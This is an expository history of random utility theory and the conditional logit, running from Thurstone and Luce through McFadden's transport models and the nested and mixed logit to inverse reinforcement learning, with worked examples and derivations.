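# McFadden's random utility theory and conditional logit, and their place in AI preference models

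## 1927–1974: From comparing stimuli to the conditional logit

Random utility theory is a family of statistical models of how people pick one option from a list. In such a model every option has a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and the person takes the option with the highest number. The analyst can describe only part of that number and treats the rest, the error term, as random. The best-known member of the family is the conditional logit, which the American economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974 and which economists also call multinomial logit. It puts the probability of option i at

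P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the option's systematic utility, the part that measured attributes such as price or travel time account for, and the sum runs over every option on the list. AI developers now use this formula to train their systems on human choices.

The problem that made the model famous was commuting. On a given morning, a commuter chooses either the car or the bus, not an amount of each. The economics of the time suited goods like sugar, which, as Econlib points out, people buy in any amount, but it suited refrigerators badly, since most households own exactly one. Empirical work also relied on a single "representative consumer" to stand for the whole market. McFadden (2001) explains in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish edition of his Nobel lecture, that economists usually derived demand from prices and income, then added an error term for the remaining variation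 in the data, which they attributed to bad measurement or consumers' mistakes. Their theory restricted average behavior but not the variation around it, which is most of what there is to explain in a choice between car and bus.

Transport planners used the gravity model, which divided a city into zones and made the flow of travelers between two zones proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. The model worked for tracking flows across a network, but it was little help in predicting what would happen if a bus line moved. McFadden later wrote in ACCESS Magazine that economists in 1971 had no theory of discrete choices and no statistical tools for forecasting them. Psychologists, however, had been working on something very similar for more than forty years.

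### Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, Luce, Marschak

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of how people judge which of two stimuli is the stronger, for instance which of two tones is louder. He supposed that a stimulus of true strength V registers in the mind as V plus a normally distributed error, and that the person names whichever stimulus registers higher. The probability of naming the first is then

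P(1 over 2) = Φ((V₁ − V₂) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. Statisticians know this as the binary probit model. Thurstone held the bell curve loosely. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes him suggesting that triangular and other distributions might be worth trying.

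The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at a near twin of Thurstone's formula in 1952. They gave each item a positive "worth" π and set

P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

With π written as exp(λ), this becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−(λᵢ − λⱼ))), a logistic function of the difference between two scores. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it to rate chess players in 1928, before Bradley and Terry. They also note that Thurstone's model and this one usually give very similar results when fitted to the same data, so there is seldom reason to choose between them based on the data alone.

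Both models dealt with pairs. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, extended the idea to longer lists in 1959, and he did it with an axiom about the probabilities themselves, leaving the mental process aside. Suppose a person offered tea, coffee or milk picks them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. Luce's choice axiom requires that once the milk is gone, the remaining probabilities keep their proportions: tea gets 50/80, or 62.5 percent, and coffee the rest. This property is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds between two options do not change when other options come or go. Luce proved that when all the probabilities are positive, his axiom holds exactly when every option has a positive number w, its "strict utility", such that

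P(i) = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

One direction of the proof takes a single line, because setting the w's equal to the probabilities from the full list turns the axiom into the formula. This was very convenient for experimenters, who could now predict choices from any longer list using only choices between pairs. With only two options, the formula is Bradley and Terry's.

Jacob Marschak brought these ideas into economics in 1960. He interpreted Thurstone's perceived stimulus as a level of satisfaction and called the resulting theory random utility maximization. In this theory, people choose what gives them the most utility, and utility has a random component. He and H. D. Block showed that for any set of strict utilities, some random utility model reproduces Luce's probabilities. McFadden (1976) observes in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that their proof established that suitable errors exist but did not construct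 them.

Marschak's framework is much less restrictive than Luce's. If people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6, no set of scores can produce that cycle, so neither Luce's model nor the Bradley-Terry model can account for it. A population of people with different but consistent rankings can produce it. Even such a population cannot produce the cycle if the three probabilities are 0.7. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices, so across a population the probabilities cannot add up to more than 2, and here they add up to 2.1. McFadden and the economist Marcel Richter later generalized this kind of test to any finite set of options.

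### The freeway data

McFadden came to the subject when Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked him to help analyze her thesis data on how California's highway department chose freeway routes. He dates this to 1965 in his Nobel lecture, but to 1964 in *Daniel L. McFadden*, his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation. The first decision-maker in the model was a public agency, and the "tastes" to be estimated were those of its officials.

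He started from Luce's formula and changed what went into it. In Luce's model each option simply has a strict utility. McFadden made it a function of things one can measure:

wᵢ = exp(Vᵢ), with Vᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + …

The x's were attributes of route i, such as its construction cost, its length and the parkland and open space it would take. The β's were weights, the same for every route, expressing how much the agency cared about each attribute. The exponential keeps strict utility positive whatever the weights are. A Bradley-Terry analysis gives every item its own score, so it has no score for an item that nobody has yet compared. With weights on attributes, an analyst can calculate V for a route that is only planned or a rail line that has not opened. This allowed McFadden to test the method on San Francisco's BART system in the 1970s.

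The weights still had to come from data. McFadden wrote a computer program to find them by maximum likelihood, that is, by searching for the β's under which the choices actually made were most probable. The quantity to maximize, summed over all decisions, is

V(chosen) − log Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

At the best-fitting weights, where its derivatives are zero, the total of each attribute over the chosen routes equals the model's expected total. If the agency's chosen routes used 300 acres of parkland, the expected total under the fitted probabilities is also 300 acres. The same rule holds for Bradley-Terry estimates. Hamilton and colleagues state that in sports, each team's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Writing a program to estimate the weights took considerable work in the 1960s, and Cottingham finished her thesis before it ran. McFadden later used it to analyze her data.

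*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published to accompany the two men's Nobel Prize in economics that year, acknowledges that multinomial logit models already existed, citing Henri Theil and Richard Quandt. The Academy calls McFadden's derivation of the model from an economic theory of how a population chooses entirely new. McFadden says in the lecture that the model was a small and in hindsight obvious step as statistics, and that it drew more attention than its rivals because he had tied it directly to consumer theory.

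### Deriving the formula from utility maximization

The tie to consumer theory is a short calculation. Let the total utility of option j be Vⱼ + εⱼ, and let the errors be independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Its cumulative distribution and density are

F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)) and f(ε) = exp(−ε) · exp(−exp(−ε))

Take option 1 and hold its error at some value ε. It wins if every rival j falls short, which means εⱼ < ε + V₁ − Vⱼ. For one rival the probability of that is

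F(ε + V₁ − Vⱼ) = exp(−exp(−ε) · exp(Vⱼ − V₁))

Because the errors are independent, the probability that all the rivals fall short is the product of these terms, and multiplying exponentials only adds up their exponents. Now multiply by the density of ε itself. Its exponent supplies the missing term for option 1, and the whole expression collapses to

exp(−ε) · exp(−S · exp(−ε)), where S = Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ − V₁)

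What remains is to average over all values of ε. Substituting t = exp(−ε) turns the integral into that of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(V₁) gives

P(1) = exp(V₁) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

and that is the conditional logit. With two options it reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−(V₁ − V₂))), the Bradley-Terry model with π = exp(V).

The result can also be understood as a race, which Yellott uses in his proof. Suppose each option has an alarm clock that goes off at a random moment, at an average rate of exp(V), and the first clock to ring determines the choice. The probability that an option's clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Taking the negative logarithm of each ringing time gives exactly the Gumbel model.

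Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley had shown by 1965 that Gumbel errors are sufficient to produce the logit, and McFadden credits Marley. It is not obvious why unobserved utility should follow a Gumbel distribution. W. A. Thompson and J. Singh offered a psychological reason in 1967, which Hamilton and colleagues summarize. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, it tends toward the normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, it tends, for most familiar distributions of stimuli, toward the Gumbel, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. It is hard to see how this reasoning applies to the choices of a highway department. The stronger argument in the 1970s was that the logit is easier to compute, since it needs only exponentials and a division. With normal errors and more than two options, the probabilities have no convenient closed formula, and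 in his 1976 survey, McFadden judged the general version with correlated utilities impractical beyond four options.

### What McFadden's converse needs

McFadden also proved the converse. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, and the choice probabilities have Luce's form (and so satisfy IIA), then the errors must follow a Gumbel distribution. His 1976 survey calls this distribution the Weibull, a name most statisticians now use for a different one.

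Yellott, who had found his own proof in 1971, asked what kind of data would be enough to establish that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. He concluded that choices between pairs are not enough. A choice between two options depends only on the difference between their errors. The Bradley-Terry model requires that difference to follow the logistic distribution, and distributions other than the Gumbel also produce logistic differences. The easiest to picture is the Gumbel's mirror image, which has its long tail on the left. Yellott also cites a much stranger example, with a page-long formula, that the statistician R. G. Laha constructed in 1964.

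Three options are enough to distinguish Gumbel errors from their mirror image. Suppose A has twice the strict utility of B and of C. Under either distribution, A is chosen over either one two-thirds of the time when they are offered as a pair. When all three are offered together, A's probability of being chosen is 0.50 with Gumbel errors and 0.53 with mirror-image errors. Choices between pairs, however many, cannot show which probability to expect. Yellott proved that once the data include choices from all three options as well as from the pairs, only the Gumbel reproduces Luce's axiom within this class of models.

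Yellott also found a weaker assumption that leads to Gumbel errors. If someone is choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, it seems reasonable that the total chance of choosing coffee should stay the same when they are offered ten identical cups or glasses of each drink instead. Among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this for every number of copies. These results depend heavily on independence. If the errors may be correlated, Yellott points out, choice data cannot identify their distribution at all.

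### Two trips to work

Suppose a survey of commuters has produced these weights:

V = −0.05 × minutes − 0.5 × dollars

A car trip of 20 minutes that costs 4 dollars has V = −1 − 2 = −3. A bus trip of 40 minutes that costs 1 dollar has V = −2 − 0.5 = −2.5. The bus's V is higher by 0.5, so the probability of choosing it is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62 percent. The ratio of the time weight to the cost weight is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10, so a minute is worth 10 cents and an hour 6 dollars. At that rate, the bus rider gives up 2 dollars' worth of time to save 3 dollars, a net gain of 1 dollar.

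Adding a third option illustrates IIA. A train with the same V as the bus would take 38 percent of the commuters, leaving 38 percent for the bus and 23 percent for the car. The odds of choosing the bus over the car would stay at about 1.65 to 1. This prediction would be absurd if the third option were a second bus in a different color, and the red-bus/blue-bus problem became the standard complaint against the model.

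The utilities −3 and −2.5 have no meaning on their own, because only the difference between them enters the formula. Adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged. Anything that raises the utility of both trips equally, such as a commuter's cheerful temperament, therefore cannot be detected in the data.

The size of the difference is not free-standing either. The derivation above fixed the spread of the Gumbel errors without comment. If s is their scale, the general formula is

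P(i) = exp(Vᵢ/s) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ/s)

If every utility doubles and s doubles too, the bus still gets 62 percent. Choices therefore reveal V only relative to the scale of the errors. Analysts usually set s to 1, so the weights they estimate are the true weights divided by s. This doesn't affect the value of a minute, because it is a ratio of two weights and s cancels out. Comparing weights between two groups is riskier. If one city's estimates are all twice as large as another's, its residents may care twice as much about time and money, or the survey there may have covered more of what drives their choices.

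The scale s also determines how closely choices follow systematic utility. Halving s in the example raises the bus's share to 73 percent. As s approaches zero, everyone takes the option with the higher V, as deterministic theory assumes, and as s grows, the split approaches 50–50. With s at 1, the error on each trip has a standard deviation of about 1.28 units of utility, or 2.57 dollars. Many people still drive because this is well above the 1 dollar that separates the two trips.

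### What the error term stands for

The people who developed this formula disagreed about where the randomness is. According to the Academy's document, Thurstone and Luce treated an individual's choice as itself probabilistic, while McFadden treated each person's choice as determined and used probabilities to express what the analyst does not know about the options and the people choosing among them.

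The 62 percent for the two trips means something different under each view. If choice itself is random, a commuter facing this car and this bus takes the bus on about 62 mornings out of 100, only because their judgment varies. If McFadden is right, then of 100 commuters whose trips look identical in the survey, 62 take the bus and would take it again tomorrow in the same circumstances. They may differ from the other 38 in an attribute nobody measured, such as having a bus stop outside the front door, or equally in taste, since some people hate driving.

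McFadden knew that the formula could not show which interpretation was right. In the 1976 survey, he wrote that a person who draws a new utility function for every choice and then maximizes it is formally equivalent to an experimenter who draws people at random from a population with fixed but differing utility functions. He preferred the population interpretation because it fits the economist's assumption that people are rational, but that fit is not evidence that the interpretation is true.

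The distinction hardly matters for forecasting how many buses a city needs, but it matters a great deal for judging what is good for the 38 who drive. If their error terms stand for real advantages of the car that the survey didn't record, they chose correctly, and moving them to the bus would make them worse off. If the error terms are slips of judgment, V alone measures their interests, and the bus was the better choice for all of them. An analyst would need at least to observe the same people choosing repeatedly under the same conditions to tell these cases apart, and the survey records only one trip per commuter.

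## 1972–2000: Testing the model on commuters and relaxing its assumptions

A transport forecast does not depend on settling what the error term stands for. In the early 1970s, McFadden found a way to check such a forecast against what commuters did. San Francisco was building an electric railway, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART). His team predicted its ridership before the trains ran and later asked commuters how they had actually travelled.

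### The BART forecast

The team estimated a conditional logit on 771 Bay Area workers it had surveyed in 1972. The forecast covered driving alone, carpooling, the bus and BART. The main variables were the cost of the trip, the time spent riding, walking and waiting, and the number of transfers. Nobody had taken BART yet, so the team estimated the weights from existing trips, then added a term for BART, based on the planned service, to the sum in the formula's denominator. This step relies on IIA, because the new term lowers the probability of every existing option by the same proportion.

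The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden recalls in ACCESS Magazine that this forecast was based very loosely on gravity-model calculations, with "a dollop of ...". His team predicted 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. BART also initially forecast 258,500 riders for 1975, but ACCESS Magazine puts the actual number at 131,400.

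Agreement to a tenth of a percentage point was partly luck. In a sample of 771 people, a 6.2 percent share is about 48 riders, and the sampling error alone is nearly a full point. But the official forecast missed by about ten times the sampling error, which is too much to attribute to luck.

McFadden judged that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of car and bus access to BART. It also overestimated how many people would use the bus once BART was running. Planners could have relied on the model's 6.3 percent forecast, but they might have gone wrong if they had used the model to decide how much parking to build at the stations. The overestimate of bus use would also be expected if the new trains drew riders disproportionately from buses, which the conditional logit does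 not allow.

### Red bus, blue bus

The economist Gerard Debreu had objected to this feature in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. His example involved recordings of classical music, and McFadden recast it for commuters. Suppose half of them drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company adds an identical service with blue buses. Drivers have no reason to switch, so plausibly half would still drive and a quarter would take each bus. The logit formula has three equal terms in its denominator, so it predicts one third for each option, which implies that a third of the drivers would switch to the bus because of its color.

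This happens because the error terms are independent. Each option gets its own Gumbel draw, so a commuter who dislikes the red bus may still like the blue one. The better of two independent Gumbel draws is also a Gumbel draw, shifted up by log 2, or 0.69, so the two buses together behave like a single bus with 0.69 more systematic utility. At the weights in the earlier example, where a dollar counted for 0.5, this is equivalent to cutting the fare by 1.39 dollars on a bus that cost only 1 dollar. In reality, the unmeasured factors are the same for both buses. If the two error terms are identical, the second bus adds nothing and the car keeps its half share.

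Exact duplicates are rare in transport, although researchers later encountered them in robot learning and language models. Many transport options do partly resemble each other. For example, a train is more like a bus than like a car, yet under IIA it must draw the same fraction of each one's riders.

IIA also made the model practical, because it lets an analyst estimate the weights from choices within a small subset of a long list of options. Knowing when IIA held was therefore useful.

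### Testing for the failure

Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 1984, turned the property into a test. If IIA is true, removing an option and discarding everyone who chose it should leave the estimated weights about the same. The analyst therefore estimates the model twice, once on the full list and once on a shortened one, and calculates

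T = (b_short − b_full)′ [C_short − C_full]⁻¹ (b_short − b_full)

where the b's are the weights that both versions can estimate and the C's are the matrices describing their sampling error. T is large when the weights move by more than sampling error can explain. Under IIA it follows a chi-square distribution. Existing logit programs already produced every ingredient.

They tried it on 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. Gas and electric dryers are closer substitutes for each other than either is for a washing line, so they removed the households without a dryer. The weight on purchase price barely changed, but the weight on running costs almost tripled. With all the households included, people behaved as if they would pay only 81 cents more for a dryer to save a dollar a year over its eight-year life, which implies that they discounted the future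 at about 120 percent a year. Without the households that had no dryer, the rate was about 40 percent, still high but in line with other studies of appliances. T was 20.9, and by chance it would exceed 16.8 only one time in a hundred.

The result rejects the model as a whole. Hausman and McFadden stress that the cause could be IIA, a poor choice of variables, or both, and that their data had several weaknesses. For example, they could not identify households with no real choice of dryer. Passing the test is not conclusive either, because the test can miss some failures. Still, the dryer example shows that assuming IIA can cause errors well beyond predictions about new options, since even an economist who wanted to know only how households weigh the future would have been wrong by a factor of three.

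### Nested logit

One fix is to let similar options share part of their error. Nested logit, which Moshe Ben-Akiva introduced in 1973 and McFadden developed in 1978, puts similar options in a group, or nest, and adds a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that measures how independent the errors within the nest are. When λ = 1, the errors are independent and the model is the ordinary logit, and as λ approaches 0, the errors become identical.

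For the two buses, the calculation has two steps. The model first gives the nest a single utility,

V(bus) = λ log[exp(V_red/λ) + exp(V_blue/λ)]

and applies the logit formula to the car and the nest. It then divides the bus riders between red and blue with another logit, in which every V is divided by λ. Set all three systematic utilities to zero. The nest's utility is λ log 2, so the car's share is 1 / (1 + 2^λ). With λ at 1 this is the unwelcome one third. With λ at 0.5 it is 41 percent, leaving 29 percent for each bus, and as λ falls toward 0 it rises to one half. The bonus of log 2 for a second bus has shrunk in proportion to λ.

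McFadden showed that nested logit belongs to a larger family, the generalized extreme value (GEV) models. Write yᵢ for exp(Vᵢ) and choose a function G of all the y's. G must double when all the y's double, and it must meet some further conditions that make the errors a proper probability distribution. The choice probabilities are then

P(i) = yᵢ Gᵢ / G

where Gᵢ is the derivative of G with respect to yᵢ. If G is the plain sum of the y's, every derivative is 1 and the conditional logit comes back. For the buses, the nested model uses

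G = y_car + (y_red^(1/λ) + y_blue^(1/λ))^λ

Because Gᵢ can depend on every option, the odds between two options can now change when a third is added. The probabilities still have a closed form, and people in the model still maximize utility.

In exchange, the analyst has to choose the nests. This is easy for buses that differ only in color but much harder for a commuter train, which runs on a timetable like a bus but, unlike a bus or car, avoids traffic. IIA still applies within each nest. Estimating λ also requires some variation in what the similar options offer, so that the analyst can see whether people leaving a slower bus switch to the other bus or to their cars. Computation was an obstacle at the time. Hausman and McFadden found nested logit considerably harder to estimate than ordinary logit, and *Approximate Generalized Extreme Value Models of Discrete Choice*, a paper from the same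 period, attributes the limited use of GEV models to their computational complexity.

### Mixed logit

Mixed logit starts from the people instead of the options. It keeps the independent Gumbel errors but lets the weights β differ from person to person, and averages the logit formula over their distribution g:

P(i) = ∫ [exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ)] g(β) dβ

Each person in this model obeys IIA, but the population as a whole does not. Suppose half the commuters prefer buses, with V 3 units higher for a bus than for the car, and the other half prefer the car by the same margin. With one bus, the overall split is 50–50. When the blue bus arrives, the car's share falls from 4.7 to 2.4 percent among the bus lovers and from 95 to 91 percent among the car lovers. Overall the car keeps 47 percent, close to the sensible answer of 50 percent. The modeler doesn't have to specify that the buses are similar,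 because the model captures the similarity through the fact that the same people like both.

Two teams had introduced mixed logit models in 1980. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved how general these models are. Their result covers any random utility model in which utility is a bounded, continuous function of the attributes, the attributes stay within a fixed range, and ties have zero probability. For any margin of error, however small, some mixed logit matches the model's choice probabilities to within that margin, for every list of options and every kind of person the model covers.

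The proof replaces the true utility function with a polynomial in the attributes that has random coefficients, then adds Gumbel errors so small that they rarely change anyone's choice. For given coefficients, the choices follow a logit, and averaging over the coefficients gives a mixed logit. The Gumbel distribution therefore no longer needs a psychological justification. McFadden and Train note that other distributions would also work but would require more computation.

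The computation is heavy even with the Gumbel, since the integral seldom has a formula and a computer has to approximate it by averaging over random draws of β. McFadden and Train's example is a survey in which 4,654 Californians each chose among six hypothetical vehicles running on gasoline, methanol, natural gas or electricity. The estimates used 250 draws per person, so the program had to do more than a million logit calculations for every set of parameters it tried. An ordinary logit would have given only the average weight on a vehicle's being electric, which was about −1.0. Their model also estimated the standard deviation across people, which was about 2.5, so a large minority counted being electric in a vehicle's favor.

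### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a good mixture exists, but McFadden and Train point out that it gives no practical guidance on which distribution of tastes to choose or how many polynomial terms to include, and it does not guarantee that the data can determine either one. Their simulations show that even detecting differences in taste can be hard. In one, two halves of the population gave different weights to an attribute, and a test for mixing was applied to 1,000 artificial samples of 1,000 choices each. At the 5 percent significance level, the test detected the difference in 8.2 percent of the samples, barely above the 5 percent expected if everyone had the same tastes. The differences in taste in this population looked almost exactly like extra noise. When each half cared only about an attribute that the other half ignored, the test detected the difference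 in 40 percent of the samples.

Later work has narrowed the gap in principle. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) proved in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* that if the choice probabilities are known exactly as product attributes vary, only one distribution of weights is consistent with them. The proof assumes the logit structure, and a real survey provides only estimated probabilities for a limited number of products.

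Most models that economists estimate are also less flexible than the theorem suggests, because they leave out the polynomial terms. Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, show that without these terms, when the set of options is fixed, an analyst generally needs at least J − 1 attributes per option to approximate every possible random utility model across all the shorter lists drawn from J options. Their example from DVD sales has four products and two attributes, one too few. The model therefore cannot produce half of the possible rankings of the four products, and no distribution of tastes can produce much switching between products 1 and 3, so a shop relying on it could drop the wrong DVD. Adding attributes, or polynomial terms in the existing ones, solves this problem but makes the distribution of tastes harder to estimate. Prices raise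 a similar difficulty. Goldszmidt, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Price Elasticities in Logit Demand Models*, find that when market shares are small, the predicted response to a product's price depends almost entirely on that price, unless the model lets tastes for price and for other attributes be correlated.

There is now also an argument for random coefficients logit, the version with linear utilities. The 2026 version of *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2023) proves that this model is the only one satisfying three axioms. An option at least as good in every respect must be at least as likely to be chosen, tiny changes in outcomes must not cause jumps in choice probabilities, and the prediction for one decision must stay the same when the analyst also models an unrelated one.

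### McFadden's doubts about rational choice

All these repairs change the error terms or the distribution of tastes, but still assume that people maximize utility. McFadden and Train's theorem explicitly assumes that people's tastes exist before they are offered options, and that an option's description does not depend on who is looking at it. By then McFadden had come to doubt that people always choose this way.

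In *Rationality for Economists?* (1999), McFadden divided rationality into claims about preferences (what a person wants), perceptions (what they believe about the options) and process (how they get from the two to a choice). After reviewing the behavioral experiments, he argued that most anomalies arise in perception or process. People distort information as they store, retrieve and process it, or they treat the choice as a task other than finding the option they like best.

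In his transport example, drivers are more sensitive to a parking charge than to the depreciation of their car, although both cost them money. A logit estimated on their choices would give a dollar of parking more weight than a dollar of depreciation. These weights predict what drivers do whether the difference comes from preferences or from an error of perception, but they are a sound guide to what drivers want only if it comes from preferences. If it is an error, a policy designed around the weights would incorporate that error. A mixed logit can let the size of the difference vary between drivers, but it does not reveal whether the cause is preference or misperception.

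McFadden did not dismiss the forecasts. He expects simple models of self-interest to be approximately right, because people adopt rules that keep them from straying far from their interests. In ACCESS, he gives the example of a map, inspired by a tourist brochure, on which an optical illusion makes Saint-Émilion look closer to Bordeaux than Margaux is. Travelers learn to distrust such impressions and add up the distances printed on the map. But people need experience to learn such rules, and McFadden thinks perceptions are especially unreliable when the options are unfamiliar, as BART was to commuters in 1972.

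## 1987–2023: Noisy choice in sequential decisions and inverse reinforcement learning

The models so far treat each choice in isolation, but many choices affect later ones. A bus company that keeps an old engine for another month saves the price of a new one but runs a higher risk of a breakdown, and it faces the same decision a month later with an older engine. John Rust, a former doctoral student of McFadden's, applied logit errors to this problem in a 1987 study of bus-engine replacement. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the study as an extension of McFadden's model.

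### Rust's recursion

Let s be the state the analyst observes, such as the mileage on the engine, and let a be an action, here keeping or replacing it. The manager's payoff this month is r(s,a) plus an error term with a Gumbel distribution, which the manager sees and the analyst does not. Three equations describe the manager's behavior:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

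P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

In the first equation, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ next month, and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. Q is the value of an action and everything it leads to, excluding this month's error term. The third equation is the conditional logit, with Q as the systematic utility and σ as the scale of the errors.

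V(s) now means the value of being in state s, which is the value of the best action averaged over the error terms the manager might see. If keeping and replacing both have a Q of 10 and σ is 1, V is 10.69. The extra 0.69 is log 2, the same amount that a second bus added in the red-bus example, and it arises because the manager sees both error terms before choosing. V depends on Q and Q depends on next month's V, but because γ is below 1, repeatedly substituting one into the other converges to a single solution. The analyst estimates the rewards by maximum likelihood, solving for V and Q again for each trial set of parameters.

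The formula holds only if the errors are independent from month to month. If a manager knows that a particular engine is defective, the error persists and violates this assumption. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say it is made for computational convenience.

### Inferring rewards from behavior

AI researchers came to the same problem because they needed rewards for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Rewards are easy to specify for chess, where a win can count 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but nobody has an obvious formula for cleaning a table well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed extracting the reward function from observed, optimal behavior, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). But many reward functions can fit the same behavior,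 and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior at all. People's behavior is also seldom optimal, and two probabilistic versions of IRL soon allowed for that.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a prior distribution over reward functions and update it on each action a person takes. They assume

P(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q*(s,a′))

where Q* is the expected future reward from taking action a now and acting perfectly ever after. The number β, which they write as α, expresses how confident the analyst is that the person picks good actions. It has nothing to do with the taste weights that economists call β. The formula is a conditional logit over actions with scale 1/β. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states and agents that fell somewhat short of optimal, the method's estimated rewards were closer to the true ones than those from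 Ng and Russell's algorithm.

Bayesian IRL differs from Rust's model in using Q*, which assumes that the person makes no mistakes after the current choice. Rust's manager expects new error terms every month and values the chance to choose among them. Q* leaves out that value, so the state worth 10.69 to the manager is worth only 10 in Bayesian IRL.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled whole paths instead of single actions. Suppose an analyst knows how many miles of interstate and how many left turns an average taxi trip contains. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce these averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P, because it favors no route more than the averages require. Maximizing entropy under that constraint makes log P(path) equal to a weighted sum of the path's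 features plus a constant, which means

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Σ exp(θ·f(path′))

Here f(path) lists the path's features and θ contains the reward weight for each feature. This is a conditional logit in which every complete path is an option. Maximum likelihood gives the same weights, and it produced the same kind of match in McFadden's freeway model.

The test data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the most probable route under the path model shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 77.3 percent for the action-level logit of Bayesian IRL and 72.4 percent for a simple rule based on travel time. Most of the improvement over the travel-time rule therefore came from learning rewards, and modeling paths instead of actions added less. Rawat and Rust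 report that a Google Maps team later used IRL on 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, improving route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

### When a logit over paths is also a logit over actions

The path formula follows from Rust's equations when every action has a certain outcome. Take σ = 1 and no discounting, over trips that end. Each action then has probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), and Q(s,a) is simply r(s,a) + V(next state). The probability of a path is the product of these terms. The V of every state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first, leaving

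P(path) = exp(total reward) / exp(V(start))

Rust's and Ziebart's models are no longer equivalent when outcomes are random. Suppose one road gives a reward of 1 for certain and another gives 2 or 0 with equal chances. Both average 1, so Rust's model predicts that travelers split evenly. For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation that multiplies each path's exponential by the probability of its random outcomes. This gives the risky road a weight of 0.5e² + 0.5 = 4.2 against 2.7 for the safe one, so 61 percent of travelers are predicted to take it, although nobody in the example likes risk. Ziebart and other colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in people's actions. Rawat and Rust show that this version yields Rust's equations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement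 Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

Even when outcomes are certain, Bayesian IRL gives different answers from the path model, because its Q* lacks the bonus for having options. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin on the same road. The action-level model splits travelers evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each, whereas the path model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the uneven split as a defect, since equally good routes should be equally likely.

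Yet 50–25–25 is the answer economists wanted for the car and the two buses. Whether that or a third each is right for a road network depends on how much the two 25% routes have in common. If they separate only at the last corner, a driver who dislikes one will probably dislike the other, and 50–25–25 is sensible. If they separate after a hundred yards, a third each is more plausible. Neither formula takes this into account. The action-level model's percentages depend only on where the junctions are, and they are different for the trip back from B to A.

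### Where the AI formula came from

Neither of these IRL papers took its formula from economics. Ramachandran and Amir justify theirs by saying it fits their assumptions and "is easy to reason with". They compare it to a Boltzmann distribution, which in statistical physics gives the probability that a system is in a state of given energy at a given temperature. They cite the economist Thomas Sargent on related preference problems in economics, but not Luce or McFadden. Ziebart and colleagues credit the maximum entropy principle to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who published it in 1957, and cite no choice theorist either. Rust, who built the economic version, and his coauthor Rawat conclude that the two fields had independent origins.

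Roboticists later connected the Boltzmann model to choice theory themselves. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the model to Luce's choice axiom and cites Debreu's objection and Ben-Akiva's work on travel demand, but not McFadden.

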